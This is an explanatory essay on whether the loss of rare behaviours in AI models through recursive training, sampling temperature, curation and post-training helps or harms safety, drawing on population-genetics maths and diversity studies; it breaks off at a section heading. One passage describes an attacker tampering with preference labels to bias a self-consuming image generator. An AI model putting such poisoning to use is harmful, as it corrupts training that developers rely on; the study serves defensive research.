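# Whether the loss of rare behaviours in AI models is good or bad for safety

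## What does it mean for the tails of a model's behaviour to vanish?

A generative AI model is a computer program that produces text, images or other material after training on a large collection of examples. A language model, the kind behind chatbots, has no single stored answer to a question. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), draws one at random in line with those probabilities, and repeats the step until the response is complete. The probability of a whole response *y* to a prompt *x* is the product of the steps:

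p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

A model is a probability distribution over responses. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) gives the usual definition of a generative model as a learned distribution that approximates the unknown distribution behind its training data.

The tail is the low-probability part of that distribution, the responses a model rarely gives. Any exact wording of a long answer is improbable, so the tail is better understood in terms of kinds of response, such as insults, refusals or wrong dates. An insult with a probability of one in ten thousand is in the tail, even though most people who use the model will never see it. It vanishes when its probability falls to zero, or so near zero that it never appears in ordinary use. Narrowing is the broader term for any fall in the range of outputs a model produces, whatever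 the cause. Operators can narrow output without any training by lowering the "temperature" setting, which makes likely tokens even more likely and unlikely ones rarer.

### Three kinds of rarity

"Rare" can describe three quite different situations, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

One kind of rare behaviour is an unlikely response to a common prompt, such as an insult in reply to a request for a soup recipe. The probability of the response given the prompt, p(y | x), is tiny.

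A behaviour can also be rare because its prompt is rare, even if the response is normal for that prompt. A model may almost always refuse when someone asks how to make a nerve agent, but so few people ask that a log of a million conversations might contain only a handful of these refusals. A new model trained on the log would have only that handful to learn from. The frequency of a prompt x and response y together is p(x) · p(y | x), which is small if either factor is small.

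A view can also be rare because few people hold it, but its frequency in a population need not match its frequency in a model's answers. A view that 3% of people hold might appear in 3% of a model's answers, in 0.1%, or never. It might also be the usual answer in one language or religious community and look rare only when all groups are counted together.

Frequency alone does not reveal whether a response is worth keeping. An insult and an unpopular correct answer can have exactly the same probability.

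### Training on the output of earlier models

Recursive training means training each generation of a model partly or wholly on the output of earlier generations. Developers may do this deliberately, by using synthetic data to supplement a limited supply of human text, or accidentally, by collecting web text that models helped write. Accidental recursive training is now hard to avoid. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million web pages and corrected for the errors of AI-text detectors. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of crawlable pages contained text that a language model had written or edited, and that this share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025.

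The claim that the tails vanish first comes from *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., *Nature*, 2024). The paper defines model collapse as a degenerative process in which the output of one generation of models pollutes the training data of the next. In early collapse, the model begins to lose information about the tails. In late collapse, it settles on a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original, often with much less variance. The main cause the paper identifies is finite sampling, because improbable outputs are often missing from the sample used to train the next model. Limits on what a network can represent and imperfections in how it learns add more error with each generation.

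Their language-model experiment used OPT-125M, a small model from Meta with 125 million parameters. The team fine-tuned it (trained it further) on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They split the training text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next generation on that dataset and repeated the process through generation 9. They ran the whole experiment five times with different random seeds.

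The team measured performance by perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 34 means, roughly, that the model is as uncertain at each token as if 34 tokens were equally likely. OPT-125M scored 115 before fine-tuning on the real text and 34 after. Later generations got worse by 20 to 28 points when the team kept none of the original data, but only slightly worse when it mixed a random 10% of that data into each round.

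Shumailov and colleagues used the first model, which had trained on real text, to score what its successors wrote. Later models wrote more text to which the first model gave a high probability, but they also developed a new tail of text that the first model would never have produced. By generation 9, one prompt about medieval church towers led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. The original rare text became less common while accumulated errors produced new kinds of rare text, so the models did not simply become more conventional.

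This experiment is weaker evidence that real tails vanish than its reputation suggests. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined the 2023 preprint of the same work in *Position*, a paper on what "model collapse" means, and concluded that the language-model result shows invented data appearing, not real tail data disappearing. The experiment also generated text by beam search, which keeps only the most probable candidate continuations, so some of the drift towards likely text may come from the search rather than the recursion.

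Images allow a cleaner test, because a classifier can count the kinds of image a model still produces. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an image generator that learned to draw thirty kinds of handwritten digit (ten digits in three stroke thicknesses, some of them rare). Over fifteen generations, each fresh copy trained only on the previous copy's drawings, and the number of kinds fell from thirty to one. When real digits made up 10% of each generation's training data, all thirty kinds survived.

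### What happens when real data stay in the mix

The chains that end this badly discard the human data after the first round. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected that developers do not work this way. Training sets grow, from 1.4 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 1 to 15 trillion for Llama 3, and the old text stays available. The researchers tested both replacing the previous dataset with each generation's synthetic data and adding the synthetic data to all earlier data, including the original.

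They trained small language models, of 9 million to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Test error rose with each generation when they replaced the earlier data with synthetic data, for every architecture and size they tried, but stayed level or fell when they kept the earlier data and added to it. The quantity of data did not explain the difference, since error still rose, though more slowly, when they enlarged the purely synthetic dataset to the same size. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) reports a similar result in medicine, where making the synthetic sets of clinical text and chest X-rays up to five times larger gave minimal protection. Keeping the original data seems to give protection that more synthetic data cannot.

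This is the main qualification to the 2024 claim, and a strong one for average performance. It is weaker evidence about tails, because test error is an average and rare items contribute little to it. TinyStories is also an odd place to look for rare behaviour, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote its "original" stories at a kindergarten reading level. In the one experiment where Gerstgrasser and colleagues looked at variety directly, with a generator of human faces, accumulation slowed the loss without stopping it. The later models still generated men and women, but seemed to have stopped generating glasses and accessories.

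Whether those face generators "collapsed" depends on the definition, and Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some define collapse as an increase in average error, whether any increase, a catastrophic one or one without limit. Others concern the shape of the output, such as shrinking variety, the merging of distinct categories, the disappearance of real tail data or the appearance of data unlike anything in the original. One concerns how much a model gains from additional data. Results that seem to conflict can therefore both be right. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises work on "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model's error from falling as data are added. This is compatible with the accumulation result, because error that stops falling need not grow without limit.

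Schaeffer and colleagues, leading critics of the collapse story, expect no catastrophic loss of average performance because they think the conditions that produce it are unrealistic. But they accept the part of the story that concerns rare behaviour. They expect models to lose real tail data, though they say it is unclear how much and how quickly.

### Where the question stands in 2026

The review by Xie and Hu, from August 2026, describes a fair amount of agreement that rare patterns fade early, often within a few rounds, and that training loops run entirely on synthetic data are unstable. Mixed loops can be stable if the synthetic share stays below a limit that depends on the task, and developers should keep some human data in every round. The review suggests a synthetic share of 60% to 90% for low-risk creative work, 30% to 50% for models that follow instructions, and at most 10% for medical,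 legal or financial reasoning. It offers these figures as advice and does not support them with new experiments.

Newer theory gives less reason to worry about the average case. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) studies a model that repeatedly re-estimates a bell curve from a growing pool of real and generated samples, with no way to tell them apart. It proves that the estimate converges on the truth if a fixed fraction of each new batch, however small, is real. But convergence slows badly once generated samples make up more than half of each batch and their share keeps rising. The proof covers the mean and spread of a bell curve, which has no separate rare categories to lose.

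Evidence from realistic training is mixed. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 language models, of up to 3 billion parameters, on different mixes of natural and synthetic text. Web pages rephrased by a model did no visible damage, but textbook-style material written from scratch by a model produced patterns that collapse theory predicts. One plausible reason is that rephrasing keeps the substance of the human original, including its oddities. However, the experiment covered only one round of training, not a chain of generations, and the measure was again average prediction error.

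Counting outputs by category can also mislead. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, retrained image generators on small pictures of clothing in which bags were the rare category. After six rounds a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags, so a monitor that counted only labels would have missed that the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of the share they should have had. Zhang and colleagues trace such gaps to noise in the recycled images, which pushes other items into the bag category and scatters the real bags.

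These experiments counted digits, bags and prediction errors, not insults, refusals or opinions, so applying their results to a chatbot's behaviour is an inference, though a reasonable one.

### Narrowing after pretraining

Post-training narrows a model's output in another way. Developers first pretrain a language model on a vast body of text, which gives it a broad output distribution that reflects much of the text's variety, good and bad. They then train it further on example answers written by people, on records of which of two answers people preferred, or by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely and the others less likely.

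Post-training can thin the tail in a single round, without a chain of generations. An answer that used to come up one time in fifty can all but disappear because raters liked another answer better. Developers often intend this, and give insults and dangerous instructions low scores to get rid of them. But an acceptable answer that raters regularly rank second can disappear in the same way.

The two routes differ in what determines which behaviours are lost. Finite sampling in recursive training causes drift, a random change in how often a behaviour occurs, regardless of whether the behaviour is good. A reward causes selection, a systematic change in favour of some outputs, which can remove a common behaviour as readily as a rare one. In practice the two mix, because post-trained chatbots write much of the synthetic text now on the web and developers filter synthetic data before they train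 on it. How much variety post-training removes, and how much of that variety was error, are empirical questions.

### The two claims

On one view, losing the tails is good for safety. A well-trained model rarely produces insults, instructions for weapons or deceptive answers, but a system that answers millions of people will produce even very rare responses every day, so eliminating any of these prevents harm. A model with a narrower range of behaviour is also easier to predict and test.

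The opposing view is that losing rare behaviours is bad for safety. A process that removes them will remove insults, but it will also remove correct answers that most samples miss, refusals of requests that hardly anyone makes, the opinions of small groups, and rare signs that something has gone wrong. Shumailov and colleagues give a version of this argument when they write that low-probability events often matter to marginalised groups and are vital for understanding complex systems.

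## Does recursive training remove behaviours because they are harmful or because they are rare?

Without filtering, recursive training removes behaviours because they are rare, whether they are good or bad. Harmfulness starts to matter when outputs are selected for the training set, such as when a person picks the image they like best or a program rejects code that fails a test. The outcome then depends on the selection criteria.

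*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) uses mathematics from population genetics to separate drift from selection. It studies n-gram models, which predict the next word by looking up how often each word followed the previous few in the training text. These models are far cruder than a chatbot, but Riis can write down every probability exactly.

### How chance removes a behaviour

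Suppose a model shows some behaviour in a fraction p of its responses, and a developer draws M responses to train the next model. Each response lacks the behaviour with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, the probability that all of them lack it is

Pr(absent) = (1 − p)^M

With p = 0.0001 and M = 10,000, the batch contains one example on average. The chance of getting none is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. In that case, if the next model reproduces the frequencies in its training set, it will never show the behaviour, and neither will its successors. A behaviour ten times as common has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being absent from the batch.

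The remaining batches matter too. There is a 37% chance of exactly one example, an 18% chance of two and an 8% chance of three or more, so the next model may show the behaviour at the old rate, at double the rate or at a higher rate still. If K is the number of examples, its expected value is Mp, and the frequency in the next generation is K/M. Therefore

E[next frequency] = Mp / M = p

The lucky batches exactly offset the unlucky ones, and the expected frequency never changes. The actual frequency keeps wandering, however, until it reaches 0 or 1, where it stays. Call the probability of ending at 0 *q*. Because the expected frequency is still p at the end,

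p = q · 0 + (1 − q) · 1, so q = 1 − p

Under pure drift, then, a behaviour eventually disappears with probability 1 − p and takes over completely with probability p.

Iglesias-Ramas, Lipani and Allen (2024), in *Population genetics*, reach the same result more intuitively. Every copy present at the start is equally likely to be the one whose descendants eventually fill the population, so a variant's chance of taking over is its initial share of the copies. They are describing the Wright–Fisher model, in which each generation is drawn at random, with replacement, from the one before. Riis proves that a model of single-word frequencies, retrained entirely on its own output, follows exactly this process, with words in place of gene variants. *Structural Drift* had already applied the idea to chains of learners.

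Takeover is very slow. In the Wright–Fisher model with 10,000 copies, the chance that two randomly chosen copies differ takes about 6,900 generations to halve, and no developer is going to retrain a model that many times. Losses come much sooner. Benati, Londei and colleagues (2025), in *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes*, derive an approximation for the chance that a behaviour has gone by generation t:

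Pr(gone by t) ≈ e^(−2Mp/t)

A behaviour that starts with one expected example per batch has an 82% chance of being gone by generation 10. One that starts with ten expected examples has a 14% chance. (The approximation is poor for the first round or two, where the exact formula is better.)

### Why pure drift does not lower the average rate of harm

Suppose a model gives instructions for making a poison in 1 response in 10,000, and gives a correct but unusual warning about a medicine equally often. If 10,000 separate lineages start from this model, the poison instructions should eventually vanish from about 9,999 of them and take over about one, leaving the average rate across all the lineages at 1 in 10,000. The same calculation applies to the medical warning.

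The result holds even before a takeover. On the approximation above, the instructions have vanished from 82% of lineages by generation 10. In the other 18%, they appear at about five and a half times the original rate on average. A model from a randomly chosen lineage will probably lack the harmful behaviour, but the expected harm across all users is unchanged.

This assumes that harm rises in proportion to frequency, which won't always be true. If a single working recipe is enough to do the damage, it may be safer for fewer models to produce it, even if those models produce it more often.

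A developer would withdraw a model that gave poison instructions in every answer. This selection by the developer would lower the expected harm, which drift alone would not do. People are more likely to notice a harmful behaviour that has become common than a useful one that has disappeared, so drift followed by casual inspection could reduce harm while letting rare warnings vanish unnoticed.

Riis also ran the loop on the works of Arthur Conan Doyle, Jane Austen and Charles Darwin, with models that predicted each word from the two before it. Generated text replaced the whole corpus in each generation. After 12 generations, 41% to 47% of the original vocabulary survived, but only 16.5% to 21% of the three-word sequences did. Phrases are lost more easily than words because all of a phrase's words must survive and appear again in the right order.

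When Riis replaced only a quarter of the corpus in each round, more than 80% of the vocabulary survived. But in the theorem, partial replacement only slows the loss, and the chance of eventual extinction remains 1 − p. This is because the retained text comes from the current corpus, which may already have lost the behaviour. A permanent store of human text, however, can reintroduce the behaviour, which helps explain why accumulating real data protects models.

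A small trial with Austen's text comes closest to testing good and bad rare features side by side. Riis added uncommon variant spellings to a clean corpus at a rate of 0.5% and ran the same loop. The variants declined and the standard spellings became more common, which looks like an improvement, but Austen's own rare words also declined. Riis therefore interprets the drift theorem as a result about concentration, which can be good or bad depending on what was rare.

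### A slight bias can decide the outcome

Outputs with a certain behaviour may be slightly more or less likely than others to enter the next training set. Population geneticists measure this kind of bias with a selection coefficient, s. If s = +0.001, the next training set receives on average 1,001 outputs with the behaviour for every 1,000 with an equally common alternative. If s = −0.001, it receives 999.

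*The look-ahead effect of phenotypic mutations* gives the standard formula for a variant's chance of taking over from any starting frequency. In the notation used here, it is

Pr(takeover) = (1 − e^(−2sMp)) / (1 − e^(−2sM))

As s approaches zero, the formula reduces to p, the result for pure drift. Each text sample counts as one copy, so the formula needs no correction for paired chromosomes. *Selection on metabolic pathway function in the presence of mutation-selection-drift balance* includes that correction as a separate factor, which equals 1 for organisms with a single set of chromosomes. The formula is an approximation for large populations and weak selection (*Impact of population size on early adaptation in rugged fitness landscapes*).

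If M = 10,000 and p = 0.001, the behaviour starts with ten examples. With s = +0.001, the numerator is 1 − e^(−0.02) and the denominator is almost exactly 1, so the chance of takeover is 1.98%. The table shows the results for other cases.

| Starting frequency | Favoured (s = +0.001) | Neutral (s = 0) | Disfavoured (s = −0.001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.98% | 0.1% | about 4 in 100 billion |
| 1% | 18% | 1% | about 5 in 10 billion |
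| 10% | 86% | 10% | about 1 in 76 million |

For the behaviour that starts at 0.1%, a bias of one part in a thousand in its favour raises its chance of taking over about twentyfold, while an equal bias against it cuts that chance by a factor of about 24 million. Few human raters would notice such a small bias in themselves.

Even this weak selection reduces the expected long-run rate of a harmful behaviour almost to zero, which drift could not do. A valuable behaviour disappears 98% of the time even with the bias in its favour, because with only ten examples, chance usually removes it before the small advantage can build up. Iglesias-Ramas and colleagues describe the same problem for beneficial mutations, which often arise and then rapidly vanish.

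Larger samples help favoured behaviours. If M rises to a million while p and s stay the same, the behaviour starts with 1,000 examples and its chance of takeover rises from 2% to 86%. Larger samples also make smaller biases matter. At M = 10,000, a bias of one part in 100,000 has almost no effect, and a behaviour that starts at 0.1% has a 0.11% chance of taking over. Modern training sets are far larger than 10,000 samples, so for behaviours that appear in them more than a handful of times, the choice of filter probably matters more than luck.

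A bias of 0.001 would still take thousands of rounds of training to have its full effect. Biases from ordinary generation settings and human choices can be hundreds of times stronger and can have visible effects within a few rounds.

### Low temperature works against whatever is rare

Temperature is a good example of strong selection with no quality standard at all. At temperature T, a model with original probabilities p(a) chooses among the possible next tokens according to

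p_T(a) = p(a)^(1/T) / Σ p(b)^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all the possible tokens b. At T = 1 nothing changes.

If a model gives one of two one-word answers to a question, one with a probability of 90% and the other 10%, sampling at a temperature of 0.7 reduces the odds of the rarer answer from 1/9 to (1/9)^(1/0.7). Its probability falls to about 4.2%. If the next model learns these new probabilities and also generates at 0.7, the probability falls to 1.1%, and after a third round to 0.2%. This calculation assumes an unlimited sample, so none of the decline comes from drift.

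In the first round, the rarer answer loses about 61% relative to the more common one. This is equivalent to a selection coefficient of −0.61, around 600 times stronger than the bias in the table. The loss is the same whether the rarer answer is a slur or the correct answer to a question that the model usually gets wrong. In the second case, each round makes the model give the wrong answer more often.

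"Rare" here means rare compared with the alternatives. If one answer has a probability of 10% and eighteen others have 5% each, the 10% answer is the most likely, and a temperature of 0.7 raises it to 13%. A low temperature makes the most likely answer more common, even when its lead is small. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so a 49% answer to a two-way question disappears in one round.

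Image generators have a similar control, called guidance, which sets how strongly the image must match the prompt. High guidance usually gives more polished but less varied pictures. In *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on its own pictures for six rounds, using four sets of images. Of all the settings they varied, guidance had the largest effect on how fast the pictures deteriorated. The common setting of 7.5 led to saturated colours and repetitive patterns, while a setting of 1.0 led to blur. The best settings were in between, at about 2.5 for cartoon characters and 1.5 for photographs of faces.

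They explain this with a model of selective breeding, treating high guidance as though each round kept only the 5% of pictures with the most fine detail. In their model, the average shifts by a steady amount each round while the spread settles at a stable level. Selection can therefore move a population well past its original tail, so that a feature once found only in extreme pictures becomes normal.

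### What a publication rule rewards

Riis distinguishes two ways generated text enters the public record. Under "descriptive" publication, models may reason at length before writing, but their text is published without any check on its quality, including its correctness or novelty. Under "normative" publication, text must satisfy some criterion, such as a proof check or a software test.

As a toy example, take a text that repeats 001 forever. A model that predicts each symbol from only the previous one learns that 1 is always followed by 0, and that 0 is followed by 0 or 1 with equal probability. It therefore generates sequences such as 000 and 101, which never appear in the original. Under descriptive publication, those sequences enter the record and blur the pattern. If a checker accepts only text that repeats every three symbols, the pattern survives, even though the model can't reliably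 reproduce it unaided.

Riis proves a general version of this. Under descriptive publication, the only stable records are those a short-memory model could have written by itself. Longer patterns can persist under normative publication if the standard requires them.

The paper illustrates the theorem with a small simulation that uses five symbols and a short-memory model that works with blocks of three. Riis measured the average number of extra bits needed to encode a five-symbol block using that model's predictions. After 40 generations, this number was almost zero under descriptive publication and 2.57 under the normative rule, out of a possible 4.64. The result is less surprising given that 80% of each generation's new text in the normative run came from a fixed target distribution, which Riis had drawn at random. The simulation shows that a fixed standard can preserve a pattern, but because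 the target was random, it does not show that the standard preserves anything good.

How a filter changes frequencies is easy to calculate. If a behaviour has frequency p, and the filter accepts it with probability w, its new frequency is

q = p · w / V

where V is the filter's average acceptance rate over all outputs. Suppose a filter accepts 10% of insults and 90% of everything else. Insults that made up 0.1% of outputs fall to about 0.011% in a single round. But suppose the filter also mistakes an unusual correct answer for an error and accepts it only 10% of the time. It then falls just as fast. A quality filter protects rare good behaviour only if it can recognise it.

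Later models can inherit these preferences without using the filter themselves. Riis shows that a model trained to predict the next token in filtered text learns the filtered probabilities, as far as its design allows. Publishing only successful work can also remove material that later models need. Finished proofs are useful for training a model to reproduce proofs, but failed attempts may be more useful for training it to search for them.

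### When people choose the training data

Human choices already filter much synthetic data. Image services such as Midjourney offer several versions of a picture, and users often keep or post the one they like. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyse models trained repeatedly on the outputs users choose. They prove that if users choose according to a fixed reward (a numerical score for how much they like each output), the retraining loop maximises the expected reward. The users' choices therefore have much the same effect as reinforcement learning, even though no one has to run it.

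This can happen quickly. Suppose users always see four candidates and always keep their favourite kind of picture if it appears. If that kind makes up 1% of outputs, it will appear among the four with probability 1 − 0.99^4, or 3.9%, which becomes its frequency in the next generation. Over the following three generations it rises to 15%, 47% and 92%. In contrast, a kind of picture that users keep only when all four candidates show it falls from 50% to 6% after one generation and to 0.0015% after two. Users' choices can therefore make a rare behaviour dominant or remove a common one.

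*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) shows the same tendency in a trained image generator. Its experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and a reward that ranked aeroplanes highest. The generator produced more and more aeroplanes as retraining continued. In other runs, an attacker tampered with the preference labels on 20% of the picture pairs. Mixing in a limited amount of real data, the standard remedy for drift, did not protect the retraining loop from this attack. Real data can restore examples lost by chance, but the attacker's bias acts again in every round.

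Model outputs may also change people's tastes. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) study loops in which users gradually come to like an output more as they are exposed to it. When training uses only synthetic data selected by users, the output with an initial advantage eventually dominates, so the result can depend on the starting point. With a large enough share of reference data, the loop reaches the same stable outcome from any starting point. Without enough reference data, an early lead may matter more than quality, much as it does at low temperature.

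### An experiment with selective feedback

Adapala (2025), in *The Anti-Ouroboros Effect*, tested whether a quality filter could prevent a language model from deteriorating. In each of five generations, Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, wrote 100 summaries of scientific papers. One version of the model then trained on all 100, another on those that passed the filter, and a third on a random selection of the same size as the filtered set. The random selection separates the effect of choosing good summaries from the effect of using fewer.

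The main metric was ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap between a summary and a reference. The original model scored 0.1746. After five generations, the score fell to 0.1684 without a filter and to 0.1672 with random selection. With the quality filter, it was 0.1746, the same as the original model's score.

The paper reports this as a 6.6% improvement, but it measures that gain from a low point of 0.1638 after the first round and the changes in the other two versions from the original model. A fairer description is that the filtered version recovered and the others declined. Two other automatic measures rose slightly with the filter, and two human evaluators preferred the filtered model's summaries to the unfiltered model's for coherence and factual accuracy.

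The result also calls for caution because the final test used only 50 articles. The paper describes the filter as having a small probability of accepting a summary that failed the threshold, but its formula sets that probability at one minus the average ROUGE-L score. With scores near 0.17, the filter would have accepted about 83% of the failures. Either the description is wrong or the filter was very weak. The experiment measured average quality on one task, so it provides some evidence that selection can counter general deterioration but very little about rare behaviours.

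### How far the theory carries over to real models

The strict result, in which a behaviour absent from one batch is lost forever, applies to models that give unseen events a probability of exactly zero. But language models give every token at least a tiny probability and generalise from related examples, so a behaviour missing from one training set can return. Riis does not claim that modern language models follow the n-gram equations literally. Even n-gram models usually fall back on a shorter context when the full one is missing from their training data, which keeps the text fluent but makes it more generic. Image generators are even further from the strict case. Yoon and colleagues note that the space of possible images is so nearly continuous that no image ever becomes impossible.

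Some evidence suggests that drift still describes neural networks well. Benati and colleagues trained a small network on sequences that moved among 30 states, then retrained it repeatedly, each time on 100,000 of its own samples. When they repeated the experiment 100 times, the first loss of a state came after about 311 rounds on average, and the spread of those times closely matched their formula, which had no adjustable parameters. They have not tested the formula on large language models, where behaviours overlap and support one another in ways that 30 separate states do not.

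If each copied item has a small chance of turning into something new, new variants in the Wright–Fisher model eventually arise as fast as drift removes existing ones. With 10,000 copies and a 1 in 10,000 chance of change per copy, two randomly chosen items will then differ about 67% of the time, however long the process runs. But because the new variants differ from the ones that were lost, a measure of only how varied the output is could stay level while every original rare behaviour disappeared.

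## How much of the lost variety was error?

A fall in variety can be a sign of improvement. Suppose a model answers the same arithmetic question sixteen times, giving the right answer eight times and eight different wrong answers. After post-training, it gives the right answer all sixteen times. The number of distinct answers has fallen from nine to one, and all eight lost answers were wrong.

People who consider narrowing benign argue that most of the variety lost in post-training was error. The quality-control component is the part of the loss that comes from a model no longer producing wrong or bad outputs. The rest is residual narrowing, in which correct or acceptable outputs become more alike. For example, if a model once reached the right answer by several methods and now always reaches it by the same one, that is residual narrowing.

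### The case that little of value disappears

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) compared Llama 2, Meta's 7-billion-parameter language model, with the chatbot made from it. Each model answered every question in two sets of open-ended English questions five times. ConflictingQA has 434 short questions on disputed topics, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark. LIMA-OE has 50 requests for information or advice, such as how to manage time better.

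By a simple measure, the chatbot's answers varied much less than those of the base model (the model before post-training). The researchers took pairs of answers to the same question and divided the number of words the two shared by the number of words that appeared in either. On ConflictingQA this overlap averaged 0.17 for the base model and 0.36 for the chatbot. But the base model's answers were also poor. GPT-4 rated their helpfulness at 2.2 out of 5 on average, against 4.8 for the chatbot's.

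Lake and colleagues compared each chatbot answer with five answers from the base model to see what content had been lost. GPT-4 rated how much of each base answer the chatbot had covered. The base answers with the most content missing from the chatbot's answer tended to be unhelpful, and the helpful ones had little missing. One chatbot answer could cover several base answers partly because it was much longer, averaging 552 words on LIMA-OE compared with 149 for a base answer.

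The disputed questions showed a similar change. The base model mostly answered yes or no. The chatbot usually presented both sides, and its five answers to a question took the same position much more consistently than the base model's did. Lake and colleagues describe this as a shift from variety across answers to variety within each answer. The chatbot is probably better for a user who asks only once.

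They also tested whether post-training had added anything new. They gave the base model a few example exchanges and a summary of the chatbot's reply to the question, then took whichever of five attempts was closest to that reply. On LIMA-OE, the base model's word overlap with the chatbot's answer was 0.33, almost the same as the average overlap between two of the chatbot's own answers (0.34). The comparison favours the base model, because it uses the base model's best attempt but the chatbot's average, and gives the base model a summary of the target. The result suggests that the base model could already give the chatbot's answers, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot can still give the answers it has dropped.

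Relying on GPT-4 to judge helpfulness also weakens the argument. If GPT-4 wrongly rated an unusual but sound answer as bad, the analysis would count its loss as quality control. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends checking automated judges against human ones for this reason, especially on perspectives unfamiliar to the judge. Lake and colleagues found no sign that post-training had suppressed particular viewpoints on these questions, but they warn against assuming the same holds in high-stakes settings.

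*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) also supports the benign view. It counts variety only among outputs that meet a quality threshold. Models trained on human preferences were often less varied than base models by ordinary measures, but more varied by this one. A model that produces many more good answers can offer more distinct good ones, even if any two of them are more alike.

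### Comparing all answers with the correct ones

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tried to measure the two components separately. They studied 13 checkpoints (saved versions) of Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, all with 7 billion parameters. One was the base model and the other twelve came from three lines of post-training:

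- The three "Think" models learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other AI models, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and then by reinforcement learning.
- The three "Instruct" models went through the same kinds of training, but started from the first Think checkpoint and used examples from more sources.
- The six "RL-Zero" models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

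Each model produced 16 outputs for every prompt in 15 tasks, which included maths, programming, summaries, stories and contested questions. Karouzos and colleagues compared only the final answers, without the Think models' reasoning. Their main measure uses a separate model to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averages the distance between every pair. A distance of 0 means the answers have the same meaning according to that model's numbers.

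The average distance was 0.32 for the base model, 0.12 for the final Think model and 0.11 for the final Instruct model. A related measure, the Vendi score, estimates how many effectively different answers a set contains, from 1 if all 16 are identical to 16 if they have nothing in common. It fell from about 3.4 to 1.8.

Counting different words and phrases would have shown variety increasing. On a story-writing task, the final Think model scored 0.80 for variety of wording, up from 0.23 for the base model, but the distance in meaning between its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

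The Think line lost 62% of the base model's variety in the first stage of training, compared with 38% for Instruct. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Instruct started from a Think checkpoint that had already lost variety. Karouzos and colleagues suspect that Think lost so much because it learned from only two teacher models. The first stage resembles a single round of recursive training, since the model learns from text written by other models.

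The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's variety on average, but they were much less accurate than the final Think model. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, they got between 50% and 61% right at the first attempt, while the Think model got 93%.

### How much of the loss was residual?

Six tasks had answers that a program could check. For these, Karouzos and colleagues calculated the average distance among all 16 answers, D_all, and then among only the correct ones, D_correct. The fall in D_correct as a share of the fall in D_all gives the residual share:

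residual share = (D_correct before − D_correct after) / (D_all before − D_all after)

On GSM8K, D_all fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in the final Think model, a drop of 0.121. D_correct fell from 0.135 to 0.050, a drop of 0.085. The residual share is 0.085/0.121, or about 70%, and quality control accounts for the other 30%.

That is higher than the 57% to 64% that the paper's text gives for maths. The table compares the shares in the text with those this formula gives when applied to the paper's detailed results for the final Think and Instruct models.

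| Task | Residual share in the text | Residual share from the detailed results |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions about format) | 83.4% | 91–95% |
| Maths (three sets of problems) | 57–64% | 60–71% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% | 62–65% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | under 10% | about 10% (Instruct) |

Most of the differences are small and could come from how the researchers averaged their results, but the one for MBPP changes the conclusion. The quality-control share on MBPP is 38% for the Instruct model, so the text may have swapped the two components. The structure of the programs also suggests substantial residual narrowing on MBPP. On a scale where 0 means identical structure, the average difference between two correct programs fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.59 for Think and 0.69 for Instruct. On HumanEval, it barely changed for Instruct and fell only from 0.59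 to 0.53 for Think.

The low figure for HumanEval also calls for caution. The base model solved only 14% of the 164 problems even once, and a problem needs at least two correct solutions before they can be compared. The "before" figure therefore comes from at most about 23 problems, probably easy ones with little room for variety.

Most of the lost variety in maths was not error. Karouzos and colleagues found that narrowing among correct answers made up 57% to 64% of the loss, which fits poorly with their description of it as "modest" in their discussion. The narrowing is modest in absolute terms, since correct answers to a school maths problem were never very different. On GSM8K, the Vendi score among correct answers fell only from 1.7 to 1.3, but the average distance between them fell by 63%.

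Residual narrowing can still include the loss of many bad answers. IFEval checks whether an answer obeys instructions about its form, so a dull or irrelevant answer counts as correct if it obeys them. When post-training removes such answers, the calculation counts the loss as residual narrowing, although most people would call it quality control. The 83.4% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the loss of good answers. A maths model that always explains a sum in the same way has also lost variety, but that seems to pose little danger.

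Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the benign view and the worried view are each partly right, to an extent that depends on the task. This seems correct, and the corrected figure for MBPP gives somewhat more support to the worried view.

### Tasks without an answer key

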